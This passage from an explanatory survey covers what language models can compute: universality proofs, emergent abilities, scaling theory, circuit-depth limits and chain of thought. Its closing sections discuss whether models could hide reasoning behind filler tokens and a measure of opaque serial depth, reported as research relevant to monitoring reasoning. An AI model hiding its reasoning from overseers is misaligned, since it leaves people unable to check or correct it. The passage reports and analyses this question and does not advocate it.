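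The codebook system passes these tests. The researchers fixed the codes before any program ran, and the network responds correctly to all 1857 rules, including those a particular run doesn't use. The symbols in the string occupy separate positions, and changing one changes what follows as the rules require. The codebook, network and loop together implement a universal machine in a sense in which a rock doesn't.

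It is harder to tell how much the network contributes. A rough calculation suggests that the codes and the network exploit regularities in the rules, so the codebook is more than a list of memorised answers. It takes about 8 bits to name one of 249 symbols, so 1857 arbitrary rules would contain about 15,000 bits. At the rate at which Zhong and Andreas's random transformers memorised arbitrary associations, the codebook would hold only about 6,400 bits, less than half of what it would need. This is weak evidence because the two experiments used different networks.

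Zhong and Andreas also examined the learned codes. When their networks add two numbers and keep the remainder, the input codes arrange the numbers in a circle, like the hours on a clock face. Adding then means moving around the circle, so the codes contain a good part of the algorithm. The network's contribution is easier to see when the task is to find the value paired with a marker. One attention head connects each value to its marker, and a head in the next layer connects the marker in the question to the right value. Fully trained transformers develop similar patterns.

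Two further experiments on the codebook would help. Researchers could replace the frozen network with something much simpler, such as a weighted sum of the two codes, and see whether training still finds a codebook that works. They could also leave some of the rules out of training and check whether the network still gets them right.

A similar problem arises in interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. Researchers often claim that a network implements an algorithm if they can find a map from its activations to the algorithm's variables. They test the map by replacing the activations that supposedly hold one variable with those from a different input and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly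 mild assumptions it can match any network to any algorithm for a task the network solves.

The experiments used sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to name Juana. Complicated maps scored 100 per cent even on random language models that couldn't solve the task, but the maps failed on sentences with names they hadn't been trained on. As a model was trained further, simpler maps also became sufficient. A claim that a network implements an algorithm therefore means more if the map is simple and works on new examples.

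Requiring simple maps doesn't fully solve the problem. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes disagreement over whether linear maps, the usual choice, are too permissive or too strict. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even a linear map can create a false match by combining a feature the network uses with a neuron that has no effect on its output. The codebook is less prone to such false matches because it acts only on the network's inputs and outputs, not on the activations in between.

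### Whether failures are only failures of prompting

Papers published between 2023 and 2025 reported that language models couldn't plan, reason logically or correct their own mistakes. Lewandowski and colleagues reply that these failures can't be due to inherent computational limits, because the models are universal computers. Every computable behaviour has some prompt that produces it, so in principle a failure can always be attributed to the prompt.

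This argument would also wrongly imply that a random network's inability to write French is a failure of prompting, because a random network is universal in the same sense.

The prompt guaranteed by the proof would already contain a planning program. To make Llama plan this way, someone would write the program, translate it into a starting string for the Lag system and let the model look up one pair of symbols after another. Writing the program is the hard part, and a person would have done it. A planning benchmark usually gives the model a problem and leaves it to find a method, so a model could fail every such benchmark and still execute somebody else's planner perfectly. The benchmarks also typically use ordinary decoding within a single context window, which the universality proofs don't cover.

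Even when a suitable prompt exists, it may be useless. The planner would be as impractically slow as the simulation in the proof. Blind search for a prompt is also hopeless, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ ten-token prompts. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that the necessary prompt may be long and have little structure, and that computational complexity limits what anyone can elicit in practice.

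The prompt also has to work at every step. If a model gets each step right with probability 0.9999, and its errors are independent, it has a 37 per cent chance of completing 10,000 steps without a mistake. The proofs avoid this problem by making the model's replies deterministic and checking every rule, but that guarantee does not extend to a deployer who samples replies at random.

Lewandowski and colleagues are right that one failed prompt is weak evidence of inability. Flan-U-PaLM, for instance, succeeded only after Schuurmans reworded its instructions. That success is much better evidence of a latent ability than a universality proof, because Schuurmans found the prompt and tested it.

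## Why skills appear that the training objective never names

An untrained network can be computationally universal and still unable to add 47 and 38 when asked, so the skills people use must come from training. Yet the training objective penalizes poor predictions of the next token and doesn't specify any skills. Researchers often call the abilities that appear anyway *emergent*, which can suggest that they arose without a cause.

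### Missing from the objective, the data or the plan

A skill may be missing from the objective, from the training data or from the designers' intentions, and people often confuse these. Addition is missing from the objective, since nothing in the penalty refers to numbers, but the web data is full of it, in invoices, worksheets and worked sums. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a text that contains "2534 + 7261 =". A model gets the lowest penalty here by giving a high probability to 9795. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, so memorising the answers is a poor strategy, and the objective rewards a model that learns to add.

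The same goes for running code. Programming tutorials print programs next to their outputs, and a model that works out what a program does will predict the output better. Someone developing a language model in 2020 may not have planned for it to trace programs, but developers now train for such skills on purpose.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) uses "emergent" in yet another sense. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Its examples include eight-digit addition with a "scratchpad", where the model writes out intermediate steps. Other researchers had finetuned models on exactly those steps to teach them this skill, but the paper counts it as emergent because the scratchpad helped only models with at least 40 million parameters.

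Wei and colleagues also note that many of the tasks are "not explicitly included in pre-training". That is probably true of the exact tasks, but a model could still have learned the skills they require from the training text. For example, the data can lack a particular sum but contain many other examples of addition. Showing that a whole skill is absent is much harder, and the best candidates for absent skills are unusual combinations of common ones.

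### Predicting a text by modelling what produced it

Much text records the result of a process that the text doesn't show. A list of chess moves, for example, leaves out the board. A network that could reconstruct the process would predict such text well. Researchers have tested whether networks do this by training them on text from processes simple enough to check.

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a small transformer, Othello-GPT, trained on lists of moves from the game Othello. Two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any opposing discs they enclose in a line. The model's vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square a player can move to. The researchers didn't give it the rules or tell it that there was a board. The players in the training games chose legal moves at random, so the model had no strategy to copy. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based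 Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), more than 99 per cent of its moves are legal. It can't have memorised the answers, because there are far too many possible games.

To look for a board inside the network, the researchers trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict something from the network's activations, in this case whether each square is empty, black or white. The probes succeeded, but this doesn't prove much by itself, because a probe might compute the board from a record of past moves in the activations. So the researchers also edited the activations to represent a different board, and the network's predictions changed to match. This is much stronger evidence, because it shows that the network uses the information. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later found that a linear probe can also recover the board. A linear probe only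 computes weighted sums of activations, so it has little capacity to compute the board itself.

*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) ran a similar test on code. It used Karel, a teaching language in which a program steers a robot around a grid with obstacles and markers. The paper's version of Karel has only five commands and no loops. Each training example shows five pairs of starting and finishing grids, followed by a program of six to ten commands that turns each starting grid into its finishing grid. The grids in between never appear in the data.

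Jin and Rinard trained a transformer with 350 million parameters on 500,000 of these examples, using only next-token prediction. They gave it 10,000 new sets of grids, and it wrote a correct program for 92.4 per cent of them. As it wrote each program, they used probes to predict the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle after the commands written so far. The probes did fairly well, and their accuracy rose with the share of correct programs during the second half of training.

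The activations might still have contained only a list of commands, with the probe doing the work of following them. To test this, Jin and Rinard kept the activations and changed the meanings of the commands. In one version, "turn left" and "turn right" swap meanings. In the other, all five commands get new meanings, so that "turn right", for example, moves the robot forward. They trained new probes to predict where the robot would be under the new meanings. A bare list of commands should be equally easy to interpret either way. The scores, which combine the accuracy for the three features, fell in every case:

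| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All five changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| Small neural network | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Larger neural network | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The network therefore seems to represent something about what the commands really do. But the largest probe still scored 76.1 when every command's meaning was changed, so it must have computed much of the answer itself instead of reading it from the network's activations. Jin and Rinard also didn't edit the activations to see whether the output changed, so their evidence that the network uses this information is weaker than the evidence from Othello.

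Both networks learned only what their data implied. The Karel examples omit the intermediate grids, but the programs and final grids together determine what each command must do. Each network also had ideal conditions, because its data recorded a single process without errors. Ordinary text comes from countless processes, many of which leave too few traces for a network to reconstruct them.

### Learning skills in order of usefulness

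A model can't learn every useful process at once. Michaud and colleagues propose that it learns skills in discrete units, which they call *quanta*, starting with the ones that help most often. Their theory makes three assumptions:

1. Prediction depends on many separate skills or pieces of knowledge, each of which a model has either learned or not.
2. Models learn the skills that reduce the penalty most before the others.
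3. The frequency with which skills are useful follows a power law, so that a few are needed constantly and a very large number only rarely.

Suppose that the $k$-th most useful skill matters for a fraction $p_k$ of predictions, where $p_k$ is proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ for some positive number $\alpha$. The average penalty on those predictions is $b$ before the model learns the skill and $a$ afterwards. A model that has learned the first $n$ skills then has the average penalty

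$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \approx a + C\,n^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is a constant. The sum covers the skills the model still lacks, and it shrinks as a power of $n$. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ is proportional to the size of the model, and the penalty falls smoothly as the model grows. This is the pattern researchers see in practice, and they call it a *scaling law*. In Pythia, a family of open language models, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083. On their theory, a model would have to learn about 4,200 times as many skills to halve the penalty it could still remove.

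The theory explains how an objective that doesn't specify any skills can still produce thousands of them. Each skill lowers the penalty a little, and the model learns the rare ones only once it has enough parameters and has seen enough examples. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the theory to explain why bigger models help less when data are scarce. Repeating the same text doesn't add new examples of rare skills.

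Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on 500 puzzles they designed. Solving each one meant determining whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contained an odd number of ones. Some puzzles appeared far more often than others, following a power law. Small networks learned each puzzle abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, but their average penalty fell smoothly because it combined hundreds of sudden improvements that happened at different times.

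It is less clear that real language works like this. In the Pythia models, the penalty for some tokens dropped sharply at one model size, but for most it fell at several. Michaud and colleagues suggest this is because most predictions depend on several skills. That may be right, but the curves would look much the same if each skill improved gradually. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how fast the penalty falls during training. It proposes a rival "domino" model, in which a network starts learning one skill when it finishes another. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the theory treats skills as independent, although many build on others.

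### Combining skills

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, study tasks that need several skills at once. They treat language as a collection of short passages, each of which takes a random set of $k$ skills to understand. One of their examples is the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To understand it, a reader needs to work out who "they" are, understand "because" and know something about demonstrations.

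They also assume that multiple-choice questions can measure how well a model understands a passage, and that mistakes on these questions track the model's *excess loss*. Excess loss is the penalty minus the part caused by the unpredictability of human writing, which no model can remove. According to a published scaling law, excess loss roughly halves when parameters and data both grow tenfold.

Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10 per cent of passages. The mistakes could all involve the same few skills, and the model might be very bad at those. But it can't be very bad at a large number of skills, because each passage uses a random mixture of skills, and a large group would appear in too many passages for the error rate to stay at 10 per cent. Arora and Goyal use random graph theory to derive a limit on how many skills can have an error rate far above the average.

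The argument moves from single skills to pairs by joining the passages two at a time. Each double passage uses $2k$ random skills, or equivalently $k$ random pairs. The model makes at least one mistake in at most 20 per cent of the double passages. A tenfold increase in scale halves the excess loss, which brings that limit back down to 10 per cent. The original argument then applies to pairs, so the larger model has the same guarantee for pairs that the smaller one had for single skills. Another tenfold increase extends the guarantee to sets of four.

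Ten thousand skills can be combined into about 416 trillion sets of four. A corpus of a trillion tokens contains 2 billion passages of 500 tokens each. If each passage uses eight skills, it contains 70 sets of four, so the whole corpus covers at most one set in 3,000. A model that could handle even a tenth of the sets would therefore handle many it had never seen. These unseen combinations are the clearest case of skills missing from the data. The number of sets also makes complete testing impossible, since checking one per second would take 13 million years.

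However, the theory assumes much of what we want it to explain. It applies the scaling law to new passages that combine skills at random, and a model can only have a low loss on those passages if it can handle new combinations. Arora and Goyal show that as loss falls smoothly, the number of skill combinations a model can handle grows, but they don't show how a network combines skills. Their guarantee also applies only to text like the training text, so it doesn't cover very strange requests.

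### Reusing what the network has learned

A network may also learn something for one purpose that turns out to be useful for another. In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Grover and colleagues (2022) froze the attention and feedforward layers of GPT-2, an early language model. These layers contain most of its parameters. For each of several tasks unrelated to language, they trained only simple input and output layers and a few other small parts, together less than 0.1 per cent of the network. By "universal" they mean useful for many kinds of data, rather than able to run every algorithm.

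| Task | Frozen GPT-2 | Frozen random transformer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restoring a bit string from a damaged copy | 100% | 75.8% |
| Evaluating nested list operations | 38.4% | 34.3% |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 98.0% | 91.7% |
| Classifying small photographs | 68.2% | 61.7% |
| Classifying the fold of a protein | 12.7% | 9.3% |

Frozen GPT-2 did better than the frozen random network on all five tasks, and about as well as transformers that Lu and colleagues trained in full for each task. On another task, comparing two strings bit by bit, both frozen networks scored 100 per cent, but GPT-2 needed only about a fortieth as many training steps. Its attention layers picked out the right pair of bits although they had been trained only on text.

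These results need some caution because each comes from a single training run. The random network also scores no better on handwritten digits than a simple linear classifier does using the raw pixels. A network pretrained only to restore bit strings scored 97.8 per cent on the digits, so most of the benefit there didn't depend on language. *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug* (2021), a reply to an earlier version of the paper, reported that a lower learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) "would invert the findings", so that training the whole network works better than freezing most of it. But starting from a pretrained network still saved training steps on three of the reply's four tasks. Pretraining on text therefore seems to give a network parts that can be reused for other tasks, although they usually need adjusting.

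In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) tried the opposite direction, from pure computation to language. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its neighbours. Lee and colleagues used a 12 × 12 grid with ten possible states per cell and a small random neural network as the rule. They chose a new rule for every sequence, so a model had to infer the rule from earlier grids to predict the next one.

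They trained models on 164 million tokens of these grids, which contain no words, and then on ordinary text, mathematics or code. Models with 1.6 billion and 3 billion parameters ended up with 4 to 6 per cent lower perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, than models that skipped the first stage. They also reached the other models' final level 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast. The grids worked better than a first stage of 1.6 billion tokens of natural text, about ten times as much data. Most of the benefit came from the attention layers, which probably learned general skills such as finding the relevant earlier tokens.

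The effect on reasoning was smaller. With 32 attempts per problem, the models trained first on grids solved 37.9 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, against 36.6 per cent for those trained only on text. On a programming test the difference wasn't statistically significant. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) applies the same two-stage approach to artificial grammars, music and protein sequences as well as cellular automata.

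If skill at inferring rules from examples carries over between very different kinds of data, the topics in a model's training text are a poor guide to what the model can do.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Wei and colleagues' examples attracted attention largely because the abilities seemed to appear without warning. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply from that size. For LaMDA, a Google model, the rise came at 68 billion. If dangerous abilities appeared like this, a developer could test a small model, find none, and then be surprised by them in the next model.

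In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps came mainly from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a task takes $k$ steps and a single mistake spoils the result. If the model gets each step right with probability $p$, and its mistakes are independent, it gets the first two steps right with probability $p \times p$, the first three with probability $p^3$, and the whole task with probability

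$$P(\text{all correct}) = p^k$$

For a long task, this stays near zero until the model is very reliable at each step, and then rises quickly:

| Chance of getting each step right | Score on a 5-step task | Score on a 20-step task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 33% | 1% |
| 0.90 | 59% | 12% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% |

The penalty on a correct token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token, so a smooth fall in the penalty as models grow can produce a steep rise in the score.

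Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models of several sizes on four-digit sums. When they marked each answer as right or wrong, the larger models seemed to acquire addition suddenly. When they counted the wrong digits in the same answers, performance improved smoothly. Using more test problems, they found that the small models could also get some sums right. They then examined abilities that others had labelled emergent in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92 per cent of these appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives credit for a nearly right answer. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that the penalty on six such tasks fell while the scores were still flat.

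The formula is only an approximation, because real mistakes aren't independent. A model that has learned a procedure may get all 20 steps right, and one that hasn't may get them all wrong. If a model gets every step right on 90 per cent of problems and every step wrong on the rest, its accuracy per step is 90 per cent, but it also solves 90 per cent of the problems, rather than the 12 per cent given by the formula.

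A jump in an all-or-nothing score can still matter. An invoice with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong line may not run. The rise from 12 to 82 per cent changes what people can use a model for, even if the underlying improvement was gradual. A tester who measures the reliability of each step has a better chance of predicting the jump.

Some abrupt improvements still appear when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training on two sets of exam questions, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese. It scored them by accuracy, by the probability they gave the correct choice, and by the Brier score, which averages squared errors in the predicted probabilities. All three measures began to improve only after the model's pre-training loss had fallen below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities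 in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists other tasks where the improvement remains abrupt, including modular arithmetic and transliteration from the phonetic alphabet.

Luck in training explains some of the sudden jumps in skill seen as models grow. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, repeating this from hundreds of random starting points. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, those that had learned to handle the longer sums and those that hadn't. The share of successes rose gradually with network size. A researcher who trained only one network of each size, as is usual because of the cost, could easily see a sudden jump where the odds of success had been rising steadily. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer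 by the largest penalty on any of its tokens instead of marking it right or wrong.

They found something similar in Qwen2.5, a family of full language models. They made 80 copies of the smallest version, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of each with random parameters, and trained each copy further on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, some copies scored near zero and others scored at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. The low scorers hadn't learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer. Much of the jump here therefore came from learning the format of the test, and is weak evidence of what the model knows.

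Baherwani, Chen and colleagues looked for the cause inside the Pythia models (*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, 2026). They compared ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model sees the digits 1 to 9, followed by 1 to 8, and has to continue with 9. All the models with 160 million parameters or more learned this, but at different times, and some smaller models never did. The probability of the right answer rose sharply from one saved copy of the model to the next, just as several attention heads began to focus on the relevant earlier tokens.

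Baherwani and colleagues then took the copy saved just before the jump and replaced the attention patterns in up to 16 of its heads with those from the copy saved just after it. Without any training, the older copy could now do most of what the newer one could. Apart from the right attention patterns, it already had nearly everything it needed for the task. A model that fails a test may therefore be very close to passing it. The tasks were simple and the models were tiny by current standards, so a complex skill in a large model might depend on more parts.

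### Predicting the next ability

Failure at one model size has misled experts before. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. But Wei and colleagues point out that Google's PaLM, with much the same architecture and objective, later passed the test at 540 billion parameters.

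The general penalty is the easiest thing to forecast, but it predicts particular abilities poorly. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, compared 18 models on six hard tests of science, mathematics and programming. The models' ranking by penalty on ordinary web text had a correlation of only 0.36 with their ranking on the tests, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Patel and colleagues did much better by giving each model a worked solution from a stronger model and measuring how well it predicted each token. A combination of such measures reached a correlation of 0.81 on tests they hadn't used to choose the combination. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to the crucial steps when given the solution.

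The same approach also helped them forecast a model's scores later in training. Over an 18-fold increase in computation, its error was about half that of existing methods. Those methods were weak baselines, though. Patel and colleagues cite earlier work which found that only a minority of scaling laws for particular tasks extrapolate reliably.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) describes a method for predicting when an ability will appear in a particular training run, using an internal change that comes before it. Howe fixed the rule in advance and tested it on two new set-ups, a wider model and a different artificial language. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in ten out of ten runs of the first and nine out of ten of the second, with no false alarms. Howe then designed a language to fool the method by making the internal change useful for its own sake.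 The change appeared in all ten runs where Howe had prevented the ability from developing, but adding a second condition based on the underlying mechanism removed these false alarms.

Howe's models were small, and the method works only if someone has already named the ability and understands its early signs. Patel and colleagues' method similarly requires a worked solution to the task. Developers can use either method to tell when a model is about to gain a particular skill, but neither can detect a skill that nobody has thought to look for.

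## How much a model can compute before it writes anything down

A model can take only a fixed number of sequential steps in each forward pass, however many skills it learned in training. A transformer is a stack of layers (62 in Google's Gemma 3 27B), and each layer works on every token of the input at once. At any position, a layer can use only what the layer below it computed there and at earlier positions. A longer input therefore lets the network do more work in parallel but doesn't add sequential steps. If a task has a thousand steps and each depends on the result of the one before, the network may run out of layers before it reaches the answer.

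### Circuits and their depth

Computer scientists study limits like this with circuits. A Boolean circuit is a loop-free arrangement of simple gates, each of which turns some input bits into one output bit. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1. The *depth* of a circuit is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so depth measures how long the computation would take with unlimited parallel hardware.

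Suppose we want to know whether any of 1,024 bits is a 1. We could connect 1,023 two-input OR gates in a line, for a depth of 1,023. Arranging the same gates like a knockout tournament reduces the depth to 10. A single OR gate with 1,024 inputs has a depth of 1.

A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a task for inputs of any length requires a separate circuit for each length. The class TC⁰ contains the tasks that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays the same as the input gets longer, and whose number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. The gates may have any number of inputs, and they include majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. Many useful tasks are in TC⁰, including multiplying and dividing long numbers.

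A forward pass consists mostly of multiplications and long sums, which TC⁰ circuits can do in constant depth. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results put transformers that answer without a chain of thought inside TC⁰. These results usually allow the network's numbers to become slightly more precise as the input gets longer, but real networks use a fixed number of bits and round after each addition. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a network stays inside AC⁰, a smaller class that has no majority gates. AC⁰ circuits can't determine whether a very long string contains an even number of 1s.

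### Following five cups

Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone swaps pairs of them, one pair at a time. The obvious way to work out which cup ends up in the middle is to update the order after every swap, which takes one step per swap.

A parallel method is much faster. It combines neighboring swaps in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one rearrangement remains. This takes ten rounds for 1,024 swaps. But the number of rounds, and therefore the depth, still grows with the number of swaps, which TC⁰ doesn't allow.

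In 1986 David Barrington proved that tracking five cups as they are shuffled is as hard as any task in NC¹, the class of tasks that circuits of two-input gates can do with depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length. If TC⁰ circuits could track the cups, they could do everything in NC¹. Researchers widely conjecture that TC⁰ circuits can't do everything in NC¹. If that is right, no transformer of fixed depth can track the cups in a single pass for shuffles of every length.

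Li and colleagues trained small transformers to track five objects through sequences of rearrangements. Networks that had to answer directly mostly scored about 20 per cent, the same as guessing one of five numbers. Those that wrote down the arrangement after each step did well even with very few layers. Written steps also give a network more to learn from, so Li and colleagues trained a control network to predict the intermediate arrangements without being able to write them down and reread them. It still did badly on long sequences, so the benefit came from rereading the steps and not just from the extra training signal.

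*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with sequences of 8 to 128 rearrangements. Without written steps, the networks were accurate on short sequences, but their accuracy fell sharply once the sequences got too long. Networks with more layers stayed accurate on longer sequences. This matches the theory, which predicts that a fixed number of layers is enough until the input is long enough to need more.

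### What written steps add

Writing a token gets around this limit because the next forward pass takes the token as input to the first layer. The network can then apply all its layers again to a result it reached in its last layer.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds for an input of $n$ tokens:

| Number of written steps | What a transformer can do |
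| --- | --- |
| None | Only tasks in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | At most what a Turing machine can do with about $\log n$ squares of working tape |
| Proportional to $n$ | Anything a finite automaton can do, including following the cups |
| Up to a fixed power of $n$ | Exactly what a Turing machine can do in a number of steps up to a fixed power of $n$ |

A very short chain of thought adds little to what a model can compute. Li and colleagues explain that if each step writes a single bit, a chain of $\log_2 n$ steps has only $n$ possible versions. A circuit can try all of them in parallel and keep the one that matches what the model would have written, so it needs almost no extra depth.

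To show what longer chains of thought can do, Merrill and Sabharwal built a transformer that writes one token for each step of a Turing machine. The token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To find the head's position, the transformer adds up the past moves, then looks for the last token that wrote a symbol at that position. According to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), many proofs of this type reuse techniques that Pérez and colleagues published in 2021.

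The lookup is the hard part. Attention computes averages, so the network has the sum of the moves divided by the number of tokens so far. Two tokens at the same place on the tape therefore have different averages. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales a list of numbers to a fixed length. Rescaling removes the divisor, so the same position always gives the same list.

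The construction needs some features that ordinary transformers lack. An attention head must divide its attention equally among the best-matching tokens and ignore the others completely. A token must not attend to itself, and the network must normalise selected parts of its activations separately. Numerical precision must also increase as the text gets longer. The limits in the table on what a transformer can do hold even without these features.

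Li and colleagues' proof needs only fixed precision. Their transformer evaluates a circuit one gate at a time and writes down each result. Suppose a circuit's first gate computes NOT of input 1, and its second computes AND of input 2 and the first gate's output. For the inputs 0 and 1, the model writes 1 for the first gate, then looks up that 1 and input 2 and writes 1 for the second. With $T$ written steps, it can evaluate any circuit of $T$ gates, however deep. But the network's position codes, which mark each token's place in the sequence, contain the wiring of the circuit. A longer input needs a different circuit, and so a different network.

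Attention in real models uses softmax, a formula that gives every token at least a little weight. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers with this kind of attention are also universal if their output can be arbitrarily long. Finding a tape position with softmax is difficult, so the transformers in the proof simulate a machine with counters instead of a tape.

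For example, such a machine can decide whether a string has an even number of a's by repeatedly subtracting 2 from the number of a's. The transformer writes S for each subtraction. Before each token, it counts the a's and subtracts twice the number of S's. It writes another S if the result is above zero and accepts the string if the result is zero. For four a's, it writes two S's and accepts. For three, the result goes from 3 to 1 to −1, where no rule applies, so the transformer rejects the string.

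Jiang and colleagues still make some idealised assumptions. Attention has to become sharper as the text gets longer, and some units must switch abruptly from off to on. When the order of the letters matters, the network also needs a fixed rule that adjusts the attention between each pair of positions. Without it, the network can't recognise palindromes.

The method is also impractically slow for general inputs. The model first writes meaningless symbols until the length of the text, expressed in binary, encodes where each letter occurred. An input of 100 letters would take more than $10^{30}$ tokens. In practice, small transformers can learn much simpler versions of the task. Jiang and colleagues trained networks to recognise prime numbers and check multiplications in binary, using inputs of up to 100 symbols. With the position rule, the networks made no mistakes on inputs of up to 300 symbols.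 Without it, they scored below 1 per cent on inputs longer than those in training.

Unlike Schuurmans's proofs, these all use ordinary decoding, but they assume that the whole text stays in the context window, so the window has to grow with the text. The researchers also chose the parameters themselves, so their results don't show that training would produce such a network.

### Dots instead of words

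If writing lets a model compute more, the model might be able to hide its reasoning by writing something meaningless. The forum post *Filler tokens don’t allow sequential reasoning* describes an experiment from *Let's Think Dot by Dot* in which researchers trained a model to do better on some problems after a row of dots. One problem was to find three numbers in a list that sum to zero. The model had up to 364 sets of three to check but only six attention heads. The dots gave it extra positions where it could check different sets, and it then picked the one that worked.

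The dots help because no check depends on another, so the model can run the checks in parallel. Each dot passes through the same number of layers as any other token, but it doesn't carry an intermediate result back to the first layer. Adding dots therefore lets the model do more computation in parallel but not more steps in sequence, while a chain of thought can add both.

He and colleagues formalized this as a theorem. They define the *ceiling* of a task as the best accuracy fixed-depth circuits can reach on it. If a model's written reasoning is replaced with anything that doesn't depend on the reasoning's content, such as dots or a copy of the question, the model's accuracy can't exceed the ceiling. The ceiling for a version of the cups task is no better than chance on long sequences if the conjecture about TC⁰ is right. When He and colleagues erased the chains of thought of networks that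 had solved this task perfectly, accuracy fell to chance.

They also tried this with open reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME. Erasing the reasoning lowered the models' scores by 52 to 82 percentage points. This is weaker evidence that the reasoning was necessary, because nobody knows how well a model could do on these problems without writing, and a model trained to reason in writing may be worse at answering directly than it could be. Shuffling the sentences did not lower the scores, probably because the shuffled text still contained the results the model needed.

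The distinction between wide and deep computation is less clear in practice. A commenter on the forum post points out that a step which normally takes several layers might take fewer if the model can spread it over many dots. The model could then fit more steps into the same number of layers, which might bring it closer to the limit but wouldn't remove it. Another commenter tested models on questions such as when Obama's wife was born, which require recalling two facts in sequence. The models did better when they named the wife first, but dots didn't help.

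Learning to use dots also seems hard. The researchers had to design the training examples carefully, and the model learned to use dots for only one problem.

### Putting a number on it

The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they don't give a figure for a particular model. In principle, a network that combined the swaps in pairs could follow 1,024 of them in about ten layers. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a measure for comparing real models, which developers can calculate from a model's design.

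Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent steps that a model can take without passing through something people can read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind count steps using circuits whose gates either combine two ordinary numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, or apply a simple function to one. A network's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same thing. The circuit's size may not grow faster than a fixed power of the number of parameters, which rules out a table of every possible answer.

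One of their examples is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The hidden units apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Part of the network | Steps | Depth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First hidden layer | Multiply the input by a parameter (1), apply ReLU (1) | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply (1), add four products in pairs (2), apply ReLU (1) | 4 |
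| Output | Multiply (1), add four products in pairs (2) | 3 |

The total is 9. The four units in a layer work in parallel, so they count only once.

For Gemma 3 27B reading a text of $T$ tokens, the same method gives

$$11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$$

In 52 of the model's 62 layers, attention covers only a fixed number of recent tokens, and each of these layers has a depth of 185. The other ten layers attend to the whole text of $T$ tokens. Each has a depth of $165 + 2\log_2 T$, because attention has to add up $T$ numbers twice. The input and output stages add another 52. For the longest text the model accepts, about 128,000 tokens, the total depth is 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 to the total.

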